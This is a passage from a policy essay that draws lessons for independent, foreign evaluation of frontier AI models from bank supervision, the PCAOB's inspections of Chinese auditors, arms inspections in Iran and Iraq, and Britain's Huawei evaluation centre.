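Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings raised the chance by 40%. This is evidence against the explanation that state examiners were more lenient because they knew the banks better. If that were the reason, the banks they treated leniently should have turned out fine. But a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, so the outcome depends partly on the same examiners' judgement.

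Bank failures, a more objective measure, were more common in states with wider gaps, and the assets of troubled banks there sold at bigger discounts. These are correlations across states, though, and a local slump could both make examiners lenient and cause banks to fail.

Agarwal and colleagues considered three other explanations: state examiners were protecting the local economy, they lacked money and skill, or the banks had captured them. The table shows how much more lenient state examiners became, relative to federal ones, when each condition changed by one standard deviation.

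| Condition | Increase in state leniency |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | about 50% |
| Larger bank | about 30% |
| Fewer examiners moving on to jobs in finance | about 25% |
| Weaker growth in local house prices | about 20% |
| Less spending on training | about 10% |

Concern for the local economy is the best-supported explanation for state examiners' leniency. They were most lenient when jobs were scarce, which is also when banks most need supervision. Staff training and quality also mattered, but the number of examiners per bank did not.

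The evidence on capture is harder to interpret. State leniency had no clear link to measures of corruption such as convictions of public officials. But those measures cover a state's whole government, and an examiner can grow too friendly with a bank without committing a crime. The study also used online CVs to count how many state examiners later took jobs in finance. If hoping for such a job made examiners lenient, states where many moved should have been more lenient, but they were stricter. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that banks like to hire good examiners. That could well be true, but there could still be some favouritism, because one number can't separate the effect of examiners' skill from the effect of their hopes for a job in finance.

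The abstract of an earlier version of *Inconsistent Regulators* gave industry capture as one reason for the differences between states, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation. The paper acknowledges that the greater leniency towards large banks could have several explanations: large banks pay state supervisors higher fees, employ more people and are harder to understand.

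For AI, it may not matter much whether an official spares a company to protect jobs or to serve the company's interests, because the public gets a report that is too kind either way. A foreign evaluator would have less reason to care about the developer's local economy, and so would a private evaluator at home.

### The European Central Bank's mixed teams

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014 and left the smaller ones to national supervisors. By January 2023 it directly supervised 111 banks, which held 82% of banking assets in the participating countries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023).

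Each large bank has a joint supervisory team. According to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*, the team's leader works at the ECB and generally doesn't come from the bank's home country. The sub-leaders come from the national supervisors, and the experts come from both the ECB and the national supervisors. If a German bank has a large French subsidiary, French supervisors join the team.

The ECB's nationality rule applies only to the coordinator who leads each Joint Supervisory Team, who should not share the bank's nationality. Danièle Nouy, who then chaired the ECB's supervisory board, explained the rule to a member of the European Parliament as a way to "foster and emphasise neutrality". Nouy (2017) admitted in *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators* that the ECB hadn't always followed it. Some early coordinators shared their bank's nationality,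 and the ECB began replacing them in June 2016, aiming to have none left by August 2017. Coordinators also have to change banks every three to five years, and the ECB planned to rotate all its own team members within five years, because even a foreigner can become too close to a bank.

Apart from the leader, the teams depend heavily on the home country for staff. Under the rules that Better Regulation reproduces, national supervisors choose which of their staff to send, though the ECB can require changes. The ECB underestimated the work and asked for 117 more staff four months after it started. At several smaller banks, the leader was the only outsider on the team.

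Staffing was still a problem in 2023, when auditors found that nine of 22 national supervisors weren't sending enough people, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). National officials also have a large say on the ECB's supervisory board, which has members from 21 countries alongside a chair, a vice-chair and four ECB representatives, according to the ECB's annual report for 2025. A German official therefore helps draft decisions about German banks.

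The ECB kept home supervisors but put them on the same team as foreign ones, with a foreigner in charge. An AI equivalent would be a British or Japanese scientist leading a group that included CAISI staff, with the right to decide what went into the report.

### What changed for German banks

To see whether moving supervision to the ECB made it stricter, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, studied 29 German banks that moved to the ECB and 14 that stayed with the German authorities. All of them estimated the risk of their loans with their own models, which supervisors had to approve. The supervisor's job was a little like METR's when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, since in both cases an outsider decides whether to believe a firm's claim about its own risk.

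The estimates feed into risk weights, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. A €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 in that calculation. Haselmann and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from several banks, at least one under each supervisor. Because these banks shared a borrower, a change in its risk should have affected all their estimates.

After the ECB took over, its banks' risk weights rose by 7.1 percentage points compared with those of the other banks. The average weight at the ECB's banks had been about 47%, so a rise of that size would mean holding about 15% more capital against the same loans. Losses on the loans didn't rise to match, so the new supervisor was apparently making the banks count the same risk more cautiously.

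German supervisors had previously let large banks use risk weights 8.2 points lower than small banks used for the same borrower, even though the large banks' loss rates were 0.6 points higher. The difference in risk weights disappeared under the ECB. Haselmann and colleagues blame favouritism towards large banks, which can offer supervisors better jobs and spend more on lobbying. If German supervisors had been trying to protect the local economy, the researchers would have expected them to be more lenient towards banks with heavy losses, but they found no such leniency.

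The German study looks like better evidence of capture than the American one, but it can't rule out that a government protected large, healthy banks because it wanted national champions, without any banker having won over a supervisor. For AI, that possibility is more worrying than capture.

### Foreign leaders and foreign colleagues

Any new supervisor might be strict at first. The make-up of the teams helps to separate the effect of being new from the effect of being foreign, because all the teams were new but some had more outsiders. When Haselmann and colleagues dropped the smaller ECB-supervised banks, whose teams were mostly German, the rise in risk weights was 8.4 points instead of 7.1. They then compared medium-sized banks of similar complexity. Those with subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area had about 3% fewer home supervisors on their teams, and their risk weights rose by about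 2.2 points more.

The last result seems too large for such a small difference in staff. If strictness rose in proportion to the share of outsiders, a drop of only 11 or 12 points in the share of Germans on a team would explain the whole 8.4-point increase, and the real change must have been much bigger than that. Perhaps the first few foreign colleagues make most of the difference, as the first neutral umpire seems to have done in cricket. Banks with foreign subsidiaries may also differ in ways the study missed.

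A foreign leader alone probably isn't enough. Across the euro area, banks whose supervisory teams had many outside members raised their ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets by 3.2 percentage points more than banks whose teams had almost no outsiders except the leader. The banks with many outsiders were also much larger, which could explain some of the difference. Haselmann and colleagues describe the foreign leader as compulsory, but Nouy's letter shows exceptions during most of the three post-takeover years they studied. Nobody has cleanly measured the effect of the leader's nationality alone.

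Supervisors from outside the home country also aren't necessarily strict. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2023 that the ECB was too lenient with the riskiest banks and applied its rules inconsistently, according to Reuters' *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). The ECB may still have been stricter than German supervisors.

### What the outsiders didn't know

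Home supervisors speak the language, know the local economy and have dealt with the bank before. To find out whether this mattered, Haselmann and colleagues examined how well the banks' models could tell borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't. The test ranks borrowers from riskiest to safest according to the model, then draws a curve showing how quickly the actual defaulters turn up. If *A* is the area under a curve, the model's accuracy ratio is

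(*A* of the model − *A* of a random ranking) / (*A* of a perfect ranking − *A* of a random ranking).

A perfect model scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.

| Banks | Before the ECB took over | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed with German supervisors | 0.518 | 0.585 |
| Moved to the ECB, with mixed teams | 0.634 | 0.614 |

The smaller banks' models improved, while the ECB banks' models got slightly worse, mainly at ranking the safer borrowers. If the ECB banks' models had improved as much, they would have reached about 0.70. The estimates at ECB banks also bunched about 6% closer together, as one would expect if their supervisors were less able to distinguish good borrowers from bad.

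The loss of information is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study measures what the banks' models could do, not what the German and foreign supervisors knew. The ECB banks' models started out better, so they had less room to improve, and they were still ahead at the end. A fall of 0.02 could also be due to chance. Some support comes from the European Commission, which thought the joint teams generally worked well but found that some had lacked language or technical skills.

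The loss in banking appears smaller than the loss assumed in the worked example for a foreign AI evaluator, probably because home supervisors stayed on the team. A foreign evaluator working alone could not count on similar help.

Stricter supervision also had side effects. Banks supervised by the ECB cut lending to the same company by about 10% compared with banks under German supervision, and cut it further for risky companies. Smaller banks took on more of the risky business. Companies that had borrowed mainly from ECB-supervised banks had sales about 4% to 5% lower and employment 2.5% lower than companies that relied on German-supervised banks. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2017) also found that banks moving to ECB supervision reduced lending more than other banks did.

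AI regulation could cause a similar shift. If only the richest developers face a strict foreign evaluator, some of the riskiest uses may move to smaller developers that don't face one, particularly if their models are nearly as capable. Total danger might then fall less than the richest developers' results suggest.

### American inspectors of foreign auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, including firms based abroad. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and review them without repeating the work. They read the working papers, interview the staff and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In AI, the home country's evaluator would test the model, and a foreign body with the PCAOB's role would then check how well the evaluator had tested it.

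Some governments have refused to let the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used those refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. All of them audited foreign companies registered with the American securities regulator. The auditors open to inspection did better work, judging by signs such as how often they warned that a company might not survive or reported weaknesses in its internal controls.

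Countries that refuse inspection may have weaker auditing for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't prove that inspection caused the difference. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) partly addresses this problem by looking at clients that weren't listed in the United States. It found that a foreign auditor's work for those clients improved after its first American inspection, beyond any effect of expecting one. The auditors seem to have changed their general habits, not just their work on files that Americans might read.

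Foreign inspection can also make results more believable. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites two studies in which foreign inspection raised investors' confidence in companies' financial reports. These are among the few measurements of whether an audience trusts a foreign check, but the investors cared mostly about money, and the inspectors came from the country whose markets the investors were using.

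### A foreign inspection or just another inspection

An American inspection might help because the inspectors are American or because any inspection keeps auditors careful. Lamoreaux found the benefit both in countries that had their own audit regulator and in countries that didn't. In countries without one, the Americans may have been the only inspectors, so the benefit there doesn't show that nationality mattered. In countries with one, the Americans improved on what home inspection had achieved, but a second home inspection might have done the same.

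Inspection by a home regulator does some good. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the introduction of PCAOB inspections, which began at different times for different companies. Share prices responded more strongly to earnings surprises once inspection began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more. Much of the apparent benefit of foreign inspection may therefore come from inspection itself, regardless of the inspector's country.

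The American bank rotation better separates the effect of an outside examiner from the effect of an extra visit, because state and federal examiners took turns, making one visit each. The federal examiners were stricter without adding a visit. Agarwal and colleagues also studied the start of the rotation, when banks went from facing both supervisors at once to facing one at a time. Compared with similar banks outside the scheme, these banks began to receive more lenient ratings, hold slightly less capital and report fewer bad loans. This supports having home and outside evaluators test together, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the outsider, because the change reduced federal examinations and total examinations at the same time.

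For AI, a second American evaluator could probably provide some of the benefits people hope to get from a foreign one, and it would be easier to arrange. But it couldn't provide distance from the American government and economy, which the banking studies suggest has some value of its own.

### China and the threat of delisting

By the end of 2021 the PCAOB had never fully inspected an audit firm from mainland China, and the Chinese government had often interfered with its attempts, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*. Even so, Chinese companies were using those firms' audits to raise money from American investors.

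Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government was preventing complete inspections. If so, companies that used the affected auditors would have to disclose this, and the securities regulator would ban trading in their shares after some years without inspection (Federal Register). In December 2021 the PCAOB (2021) formally found that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were preventing complete inspections. Nicodemus (2022) reported that by July 2022 the companies at risk were trying various ways to comply with the law or get around it.

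American and Chinese regulators reached an access agreement in August 2022, which the PCAOB then tested on KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to TMTPost, the board chose the two firms without consulting the Chinese government, saw complete working papers, kept what it needed and could question everyone involved in the audits. On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) withdrew its finding against China and credited the law for its leverage. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* noted that this potentially kept hundreds of Chinese companies from being removed from American exchanges. Later that month, Congress shortened the time before a trading ban, which made another refusal of access riskier.

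The PCAOB published the reports on its first inspections in May 2023, according to its timeline, *All International Updates*. Inspectors found serious faults in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each of these seven audits, the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. Eight audits are too few to show that Chinese auditors are worse than others, especially as inspectors tend to choose risky ones. But a regulator that relied on China's assurances would have missed these faults.

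The PCAOB's penalties don't suggest that the American regulator is hostile to Chinese audit firms, even though the two countries are rivals. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million. Five months later it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, a record. The offences differed, so the amounts don't measure bias, but they show that the board was willing to punish a firm from a friendly country.

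The PCAOB was still using its access in July 2025, when it permanently barred a Hong Kong audit firm and its only partner over work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Despite the agreement, the law still requires the board to determine whether any government is obstructing it, and a new finding against China would restart the countdown, according to the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*.

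### Power over the market

All these outsiders had legal powers. Federal bank examiners can seek orders against a bank or the removal of its managers, and the ECB can make a bank hold more capital. State examiners and German supervisors had strong powers too, so power alone doesn't explain why the outsiders were stricter. But without legal powers, the outsiders might never have seen the records they based their judgements on. No study here covers an outsider that depends on voluntary cooperation, as most foreign AI evaluators do.

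Britain had no equivalent of the delisting threat when AISI lost its early access in September 2026, so it had to rely on lobbying. The lobbying succeeded in much less time than the PCAOB took to gain access in China. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are closer to the PCAOB's, because both depend on companies wanting access to the regulator's market.

Using market access as leverage can be slow. The 2020 law took two years to produce a complete inspection, and the public saw the results nearly five months after that. That delay is tolerable for auditors, who do similar work every year. A frontier model could be several generations out of date by then, so a right to test models before release would have to exist before anyone had a particular model in mind.

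Threatening to bar a developer from a market works only if the developer is unwilling to lose that market. The United States, the European Union and China could each make that threat credibly, but each has its own AI companies to promote. A small country with no large developer would be a more neutral evaluator, but an American company could give up its customers there rather than comply.

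## Arms inspectors: refusal by nationality and the risk of spying

Arms inspectors can enter a country only if its government lets them in, and governments usually approve or refuse each inspector by name. They want that power partly because inspectors can spy, as American intelligence apparently did through United Nations inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. But a government can also use it to remove the most effective inspectors, as Iran did in 2023. Two treaties go further and bar inspectors who are citizens of either the accusing or the accused country, which is stricter than requiring a foreign evaluator.

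### How the nuclear inspectorate picks its people

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Most of these countries have signed an agreement based on INFCIRC/153, a standard text from the early 1970s.

Under the standard agreement, the agency's director general sends the government the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each proposed inspector. The government has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, the agency must propose someone else. The government can also change its mind at any time, without having to give a reason, and the director general must then withdraw the inspector's designation for that country. The agreement doesn't exclude any nationality, but because the government knows each inspector's nationality, it can easily refuse inspectors from a particular country.

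The main check on this power is political. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries.

### Iran's refusals

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors who were experts in enrichment, the process that can turn reactor fuel into bomb material. The agency's director general, Grossi (2023), said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that this removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency "formally permitted" it.

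Iran's foreign ministry called the withdrawal retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Press reports at the time cited a diplomat who said the inspectors were French and German. If so, Iran punished individual experts for their governments' actions, although IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government.

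"A third" probably understates the agency's loss. Dawn (2024) reported that Iran had barred most of the agency's enrichment experts. Both descriptions can be true, because the core group could include people with other specialities.

The board did little to reverse the decision. It took no action at its November 2023 meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024 it called on Iran to take the inspectors back, and Iran's nuclear chief replied that its position would "remain as it is", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2024, Iran agreed to consider four other experienced inspectors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) notes that these could not include any Iran had removed.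 The board then passed another critical resolution, and in December Iran refused all four.

In the same month, Iran agreed to more frequent and intensive inspections at its Fordow enrichment plant, where it had sharply increased production of uranium enriched to 60%. So the agency got more inspections there but not the extra experts it had asked for. A developer could similarly offer AI evaluators more time with a model while keeping out the people most likely to find its faults.

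Since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the main question has been whether anyone can inspect them at all. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), says the agency had recently had access to only one declared site, the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It doesn't mention the excluded inspectors. In November, Bushehr was still the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

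Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the UN agency must keep what it learns confidential. Iran had earlier accused the agency of sharing sensitive data with Israel and the United States, as Iran International reported, but it hasn't shown that this happened. Still, a reward of that size gives anyone with access to the inspectors' files something valuable to sell. The same would be true of an evaluator with a frontier developer's secrets.

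### Treaties that exclude both sides

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member country that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of a particular site. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows "no national of the requesting State Party or the inspected State Party" on the team. The protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty has the same rule for inspections of suspected nuclear explosions. An American analysis of the protocol, *On-Site Inspections*, says the rule helps keep inspections objective and "avoid even the appearance of favoritism" towards either country.

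Applied to AI, this rule would bar American evaluators from testing an American model. It would also bar them from testing a Chinese model at America's request, which a rule that only required evaluators to be foreign would allow. Evaluators from an ally such as Britain could still take part in both tests.

Under the test-ban treaty, the country that requests an inspection can propose an observer, who may be one of its own citizens, but the inspected country can refuse that person. A similar rule for AI evaluations could let a rival government watch a test without letting it run the test or write the report.

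Both treaties also let countries object to individual inspectors, but they limit this power more than the IAEA's agreement does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* sets out the procedure:

- A country receives the names, nationalities and qualifications of the proposed inspectors in advance, and has accepted them unless it objects in writing within 30 days.
- It can object later too, but the objection takes 30 days to come into effect.
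- Once it has received notice of an inspection, it can't have anyone removed from that team.
- It must accept enough inspectors to keep the system working.

These limits make it hard for a government to wait until it knows which inspectors are coming and then object. But no dispute over a challenge inspection has tested them. No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, and the test-ban treaty has never come into force. Cricket therefore provides much better evidence than either treaty of what happens when a rule excludes people by nationality.

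### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few employees of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts and kept paying them, and the United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane.

With this help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. It also gathered evidence that led Iraq to admit in 1995 to a biological weapons programme it had denied. But some of the governments that supplied the experts had fought Iraq and still wanted intelligence on its leaders and armed forces.

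Iraq tried to choose its inspectors by nationality. In November 1997 it expelled the Americans who worked for UNSCOM. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat in charge, withdrew nearly everyone else rather than let Iraq choose who stayed. The Americans returned about a week later, after Russia negotiated with Iraq.

Former inspectors have publicly described how UNSCOM intercepted Iraqi communications from 1996 to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons, using equipment and staff from several governments. In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had also used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for itself. In March the *Post*, citing American officials and documents, reported that American agents had worked undercover in UNSCOM for three years. It said that, without telling UNSCOM, they had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures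 from the inspectors' cameras.

People still dispute how much UNSCOM's leaders knew and what the United States did with the information. The American government said it had been helping the inspectors do their job. Butler denied approving spying for any one country. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in 1998, said the United States had taken control of the eavesdropping and used it for its own purposes. Critics also suspected that American and British planners had used information from the inspections to help choose targets for bombing Iraq in December 1998. This is plausible, because some of the bombs hit Saddam Hussein's security services, but the two governments never published the intelligence behind their target lists.

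UNSCOM left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq never let it back in. The spying also discredited inspectors who had nothing to do with it, because outsiders couldn't tell who was working for whom. Countries that wanted to end the inspections had a good reason to question UNSCOM's findings, including accurate ones.

### New staffing rules, and a result that Washington didn't believe

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, so they could not take instructions from their governments. The UN paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue, which it then controlled. UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return.

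These rules changed who employed the inspectors but didn't restrict their citizenship. Americans could still join, but the American government could no longer lend UNMOVIC its staff. Some people feared that the best weapons experts wouldn't leave secure government jobs for a UN contract. AI institutes could face the same difficulty. In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to exchange staff, which is a good way to share scarce skills. But the exchange would be awkward if one of them had to convince China that it was independent of the other.

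UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. It found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its banned weapons programmes, but said Iraq hadn't accounted for all of its old weapons. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. An American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles, so UNMOVIC's assessment had been much more accurate than the American government's.

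The American government chose to believe its own intelligence over the inspectors' findings. An evaluator can be independent and right and still fail to convince a powerful government. Publishing the evidence helps others judge who was right, but may not change that government's mind in time.

### How to inspect without learning too much

Arms inspectorates can limit what inspectors learn or take away in several ways. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors and the host negotiate what the team may see, which is called "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit laboratory tests to checking for particular banned chemicals, so that a sample doesn't reveal a company's secret recipe. In exceptional cases, it can let only individual inspectors into part of a site.

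In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host can hide things to protect national security, but it can't use national security as an excuse to hide a violation.

Under managed access, though, the host can take up to 108 hours from the team's arrival in the country to let it into the site. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving in the meantime, but people and their private cars can leave without a search. Those 108 hours may not be enough to remove every trace of a chemical weapon, but an employee could carry a model's weights out on a small drive in much less time.

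The host can also let inspectors choose a fixed number of buildings at random. This limits what they see without letting the host decide where they look. The same method would work for computer records. If a share *v* of a very large set of records shows a violation, and inspectors check *n* records at random, the chance that they see at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *v*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the records show a violation, checking 50 gives inspectors a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and checking 300 gives them a 95% chance, even in an archive of a million records. But this works only if the archive is complete and the inspectors can recognise a violation.

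An information barrier goes further by hiding the measurements themselves. To confirm that a container holds a nuclear warhead, for instance, a machine could measure the radiation coming from it and show inspectors only a green or red light. The measurements, which could reveal the warhead's design, stay inside the machine. The host has to trust that the machine isn't secretly sending data out, and the inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, but their governments never put them into routine use.

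Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if inspectors get enough of them. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how many times inspectors could ask them.

Rules on equipment protect both sides too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectorate keeps and calibrates its own instruments and protects them against tampering. The host can check them on arrival and turn away anything that doesn't match the approved description. Such a check might have exposed the listening equipment in UNSCOM's relay system, although a well-disguised device could still pass.

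Inspectorates also have legal duties to keep secrets. The chemical convention has a confidentiality annex with the same legal force as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The IAEA's standard agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns, except for what its board and certain staff need. The agency can examine the most sensitive design documents on the country's premises, much as the Illinois law lets AI developers make auditors read documents on site.

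Confidentiality makes it harder to convince the public, but it needn't let one government control the findings. The IAEA sends its reports on Iran to its member countries first. Its board published the February 2025 report after seven days and the June 2026 report after six. An AI inspectorate could do the same with dangerous findings, so the developer's government couldn't suppress them alone.

### Adapting these tools to AI agreements

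Researchers have proposed similar tools for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six layers of checks, including security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Using several layers would make cheating harder because a country would have to defeat all of them. But researchers don't yet know how best to combine them, and a bad combination could create new weaknesses.

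A monitoring system could let inspectors check whether a data centre follows agreed rules without seeing the model. A sealed device in the data centre would record a short digital fingerprint of the data that passes between chips, while the data itself stays with the host. Inspectors would later choose a few periods at random, and the host would feed the data from those periods into a separate computer that both sides have checked. That computer would confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, repeat the calculations and report only whether they broke the rules.

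This combines random selection, sealed equipment and an information barrier, and each part has unsolved problems.

| Tool | AI version | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Evaluators use a model on the developer's servers without seeing its weights | Whether rival governments would accept the results |
| Random selection | Inspectors choose which recorded calculations to repeat | Whether a country could use chips that nobody is monitoring |
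| Information barrier | A computer reports only whether the calculations broke a rule | Whether both sides would trust the same computer |
| Sealed equipment | A device monitors the chips for months | Whether it can resist tampering by the government that controls the building |

Managed access is the most familiar of these for AI, since most outside evaluators already work without seeing the weights. But they generally have the developer's cooperation. A government that wanted to cheat could give inspectors a different model from the one it was using, and no rival inspectorate has had to deal with that.

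*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that many of the ideal technical tools aren't feasible yet, but argues that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. This seems right for counting chips or checking that a building is what its owner says it is. But relying on inspectors instead of technical tools makes it more important who the inspectors are, because they have to enter some of the most valuable buildings in a rival country, which brings back the problems of refusal and spying that arose in Iran and Iraq.

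### What a veto costs

Which inspectors a host government refuses matters more than how many. Suppose an inspectorate has 12 qualified people, only four of whom could recognise a certain kind of fault. A team of three picked at random has a 75% chance of including at least one of those four. If the government refuses three of the 12 at random, the chance stays at 75%. If it refuses three of the four who could recognise the fault, the chance falls to 33%, although the inspectorate still has enough people to send a full team.

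AI evaluation is particularly vulnerable to this because so few people do it. Brundage and colleagues guessed that there were a few hundred specialists, and even fewer can test for any one danger. A government could exclude most leading foreign experts on AI hacking, for example, by refusing just a few people, and it might be able to justify each refusal on security grounds.

Some refusals would be reasonable. UNSCOM shows that a government can be right to suspect inspectors of spying, and foreign evaluators might have close ties to an intelligence service. A government that cannot refuse individual evaluators might refuse the whole inspection, as the White House briefly did when it wanted new models kept from AISI until American officials had tested them. A limited veto could therefore let in more foreign evaluators than no veto.

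The chemical convention's limits on refusing inspectors would be a good starting point for AI. Governments would approve a list of evaluators well before any model was ready, and they couldn't remove anyone once a test had been announced. They would also have to accept a minimum number of experts in each type of danger, because an overall minimum would still let them exclude every hacking specialist. Publishing the number of refusals and the specialities of those refused would help outsiders see a pattern. Security vetting, which Britain requires of staff at its centre for examining Huawei's equipment, might reduce refusals, but it would give the vetting government another way to choose its evaluators.

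None of this would stop a government willing to ignore criticism. The IAEA's board had a procedure for obstructive refusals, but Iran still kept the inspectors out. A working system would need a penalty the government cared about, like the delisting threat that opened Chinese audit firms to American inspectors.

### Weighing uranium and judging a model

Nuclear inspectors mostly check quantities that a government has declared. They compare how much nuclear material the records say a site should have with how much they find there:

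material unaccounted for = recorded amount − measured amount.

The agency reports the result with its margin of error. For example, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began in June 2025, and it had verified 432.9 kg of that. An inspector from any country should get nearly the same figures using the same scales and samples.

Arms inspectors can weigh uranium, but AI evaluators have nothing comparable to measure. If a developer claims that its model can't give much help to someone building a biological weapon, evaluators have to decide which tasks would test this and how much help is too much, and they don't yet agree on the methods. In the AI institutes' first joint exercise, even a standard reading test produced scores more than nine points apart for the same model. Evaluators' preferences can therefore affect the result more than inspectors'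 preferences can. So neutrality probably matters more in AI evaluation, but so does expertise, and a nationality rule that improves one could easily reduce the other.

The difference is one of degree, because nuclear inspectors also make difficult judgements, and experience matters most when they do. In 2020, IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin in Iran, and the agency concluded that Iran had run an undeclared uranium-processing plant there until 2003. Iran had demolished most of the buildings by 2020, and it denies that it had anything to declare there.

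An agreement to limit the number of AI chips, or the amount of computing used to train a model, would be closer to nuclear safeguards, because inspectors could count chips and calculations. A machine that gives only a yes-or-no result could check such a limit without showing inspectors the model. But a developer could stay within the limit and still build a model with weak safeguards, and the machine wouldn't reveal that.

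Another difference is that governments sign arms treaties, while most frontier models belong to companies. That need not prevent inspections, since the chemical convention already provides for them at private chemical plants. Governments that sign it use their own laws to make companies admit the inspectors. The United States would have to agree to a similar arrangement before it could cover American AI models.

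## Britain's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010 to look for security flaws in equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its engineers, but British officials vetted them and approved their work. The engineers therefore came from outside Huawei's home country but depended on Huawei for their pay. They exposed serious defects in Huawei's products, but for years they couldn't show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Their findings also didn't decide whether Britain kept the equipment.

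### Why Huawei agreed to it

BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone and broadband network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 and began installing its equipment in 2007. Intelligence officials warned that the Chinese state might exploit flaws in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. As other British operators started buying from Huawei, the government suggested an evaluation centre, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. The government wanted the centre to reduce the risk of using Huawei to roughly that of using other large suppliers, but did not expect it to find every flaw.

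Huawei had a commercial reason to cooperate, because American and Australian politicians distrusted it and a good record in Britain could help it win contracts elsewhere. In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all UK nationals. Its director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He controlled the budget and hiring, and no Chinese manager had a say in the technical staff's pay or promotion.

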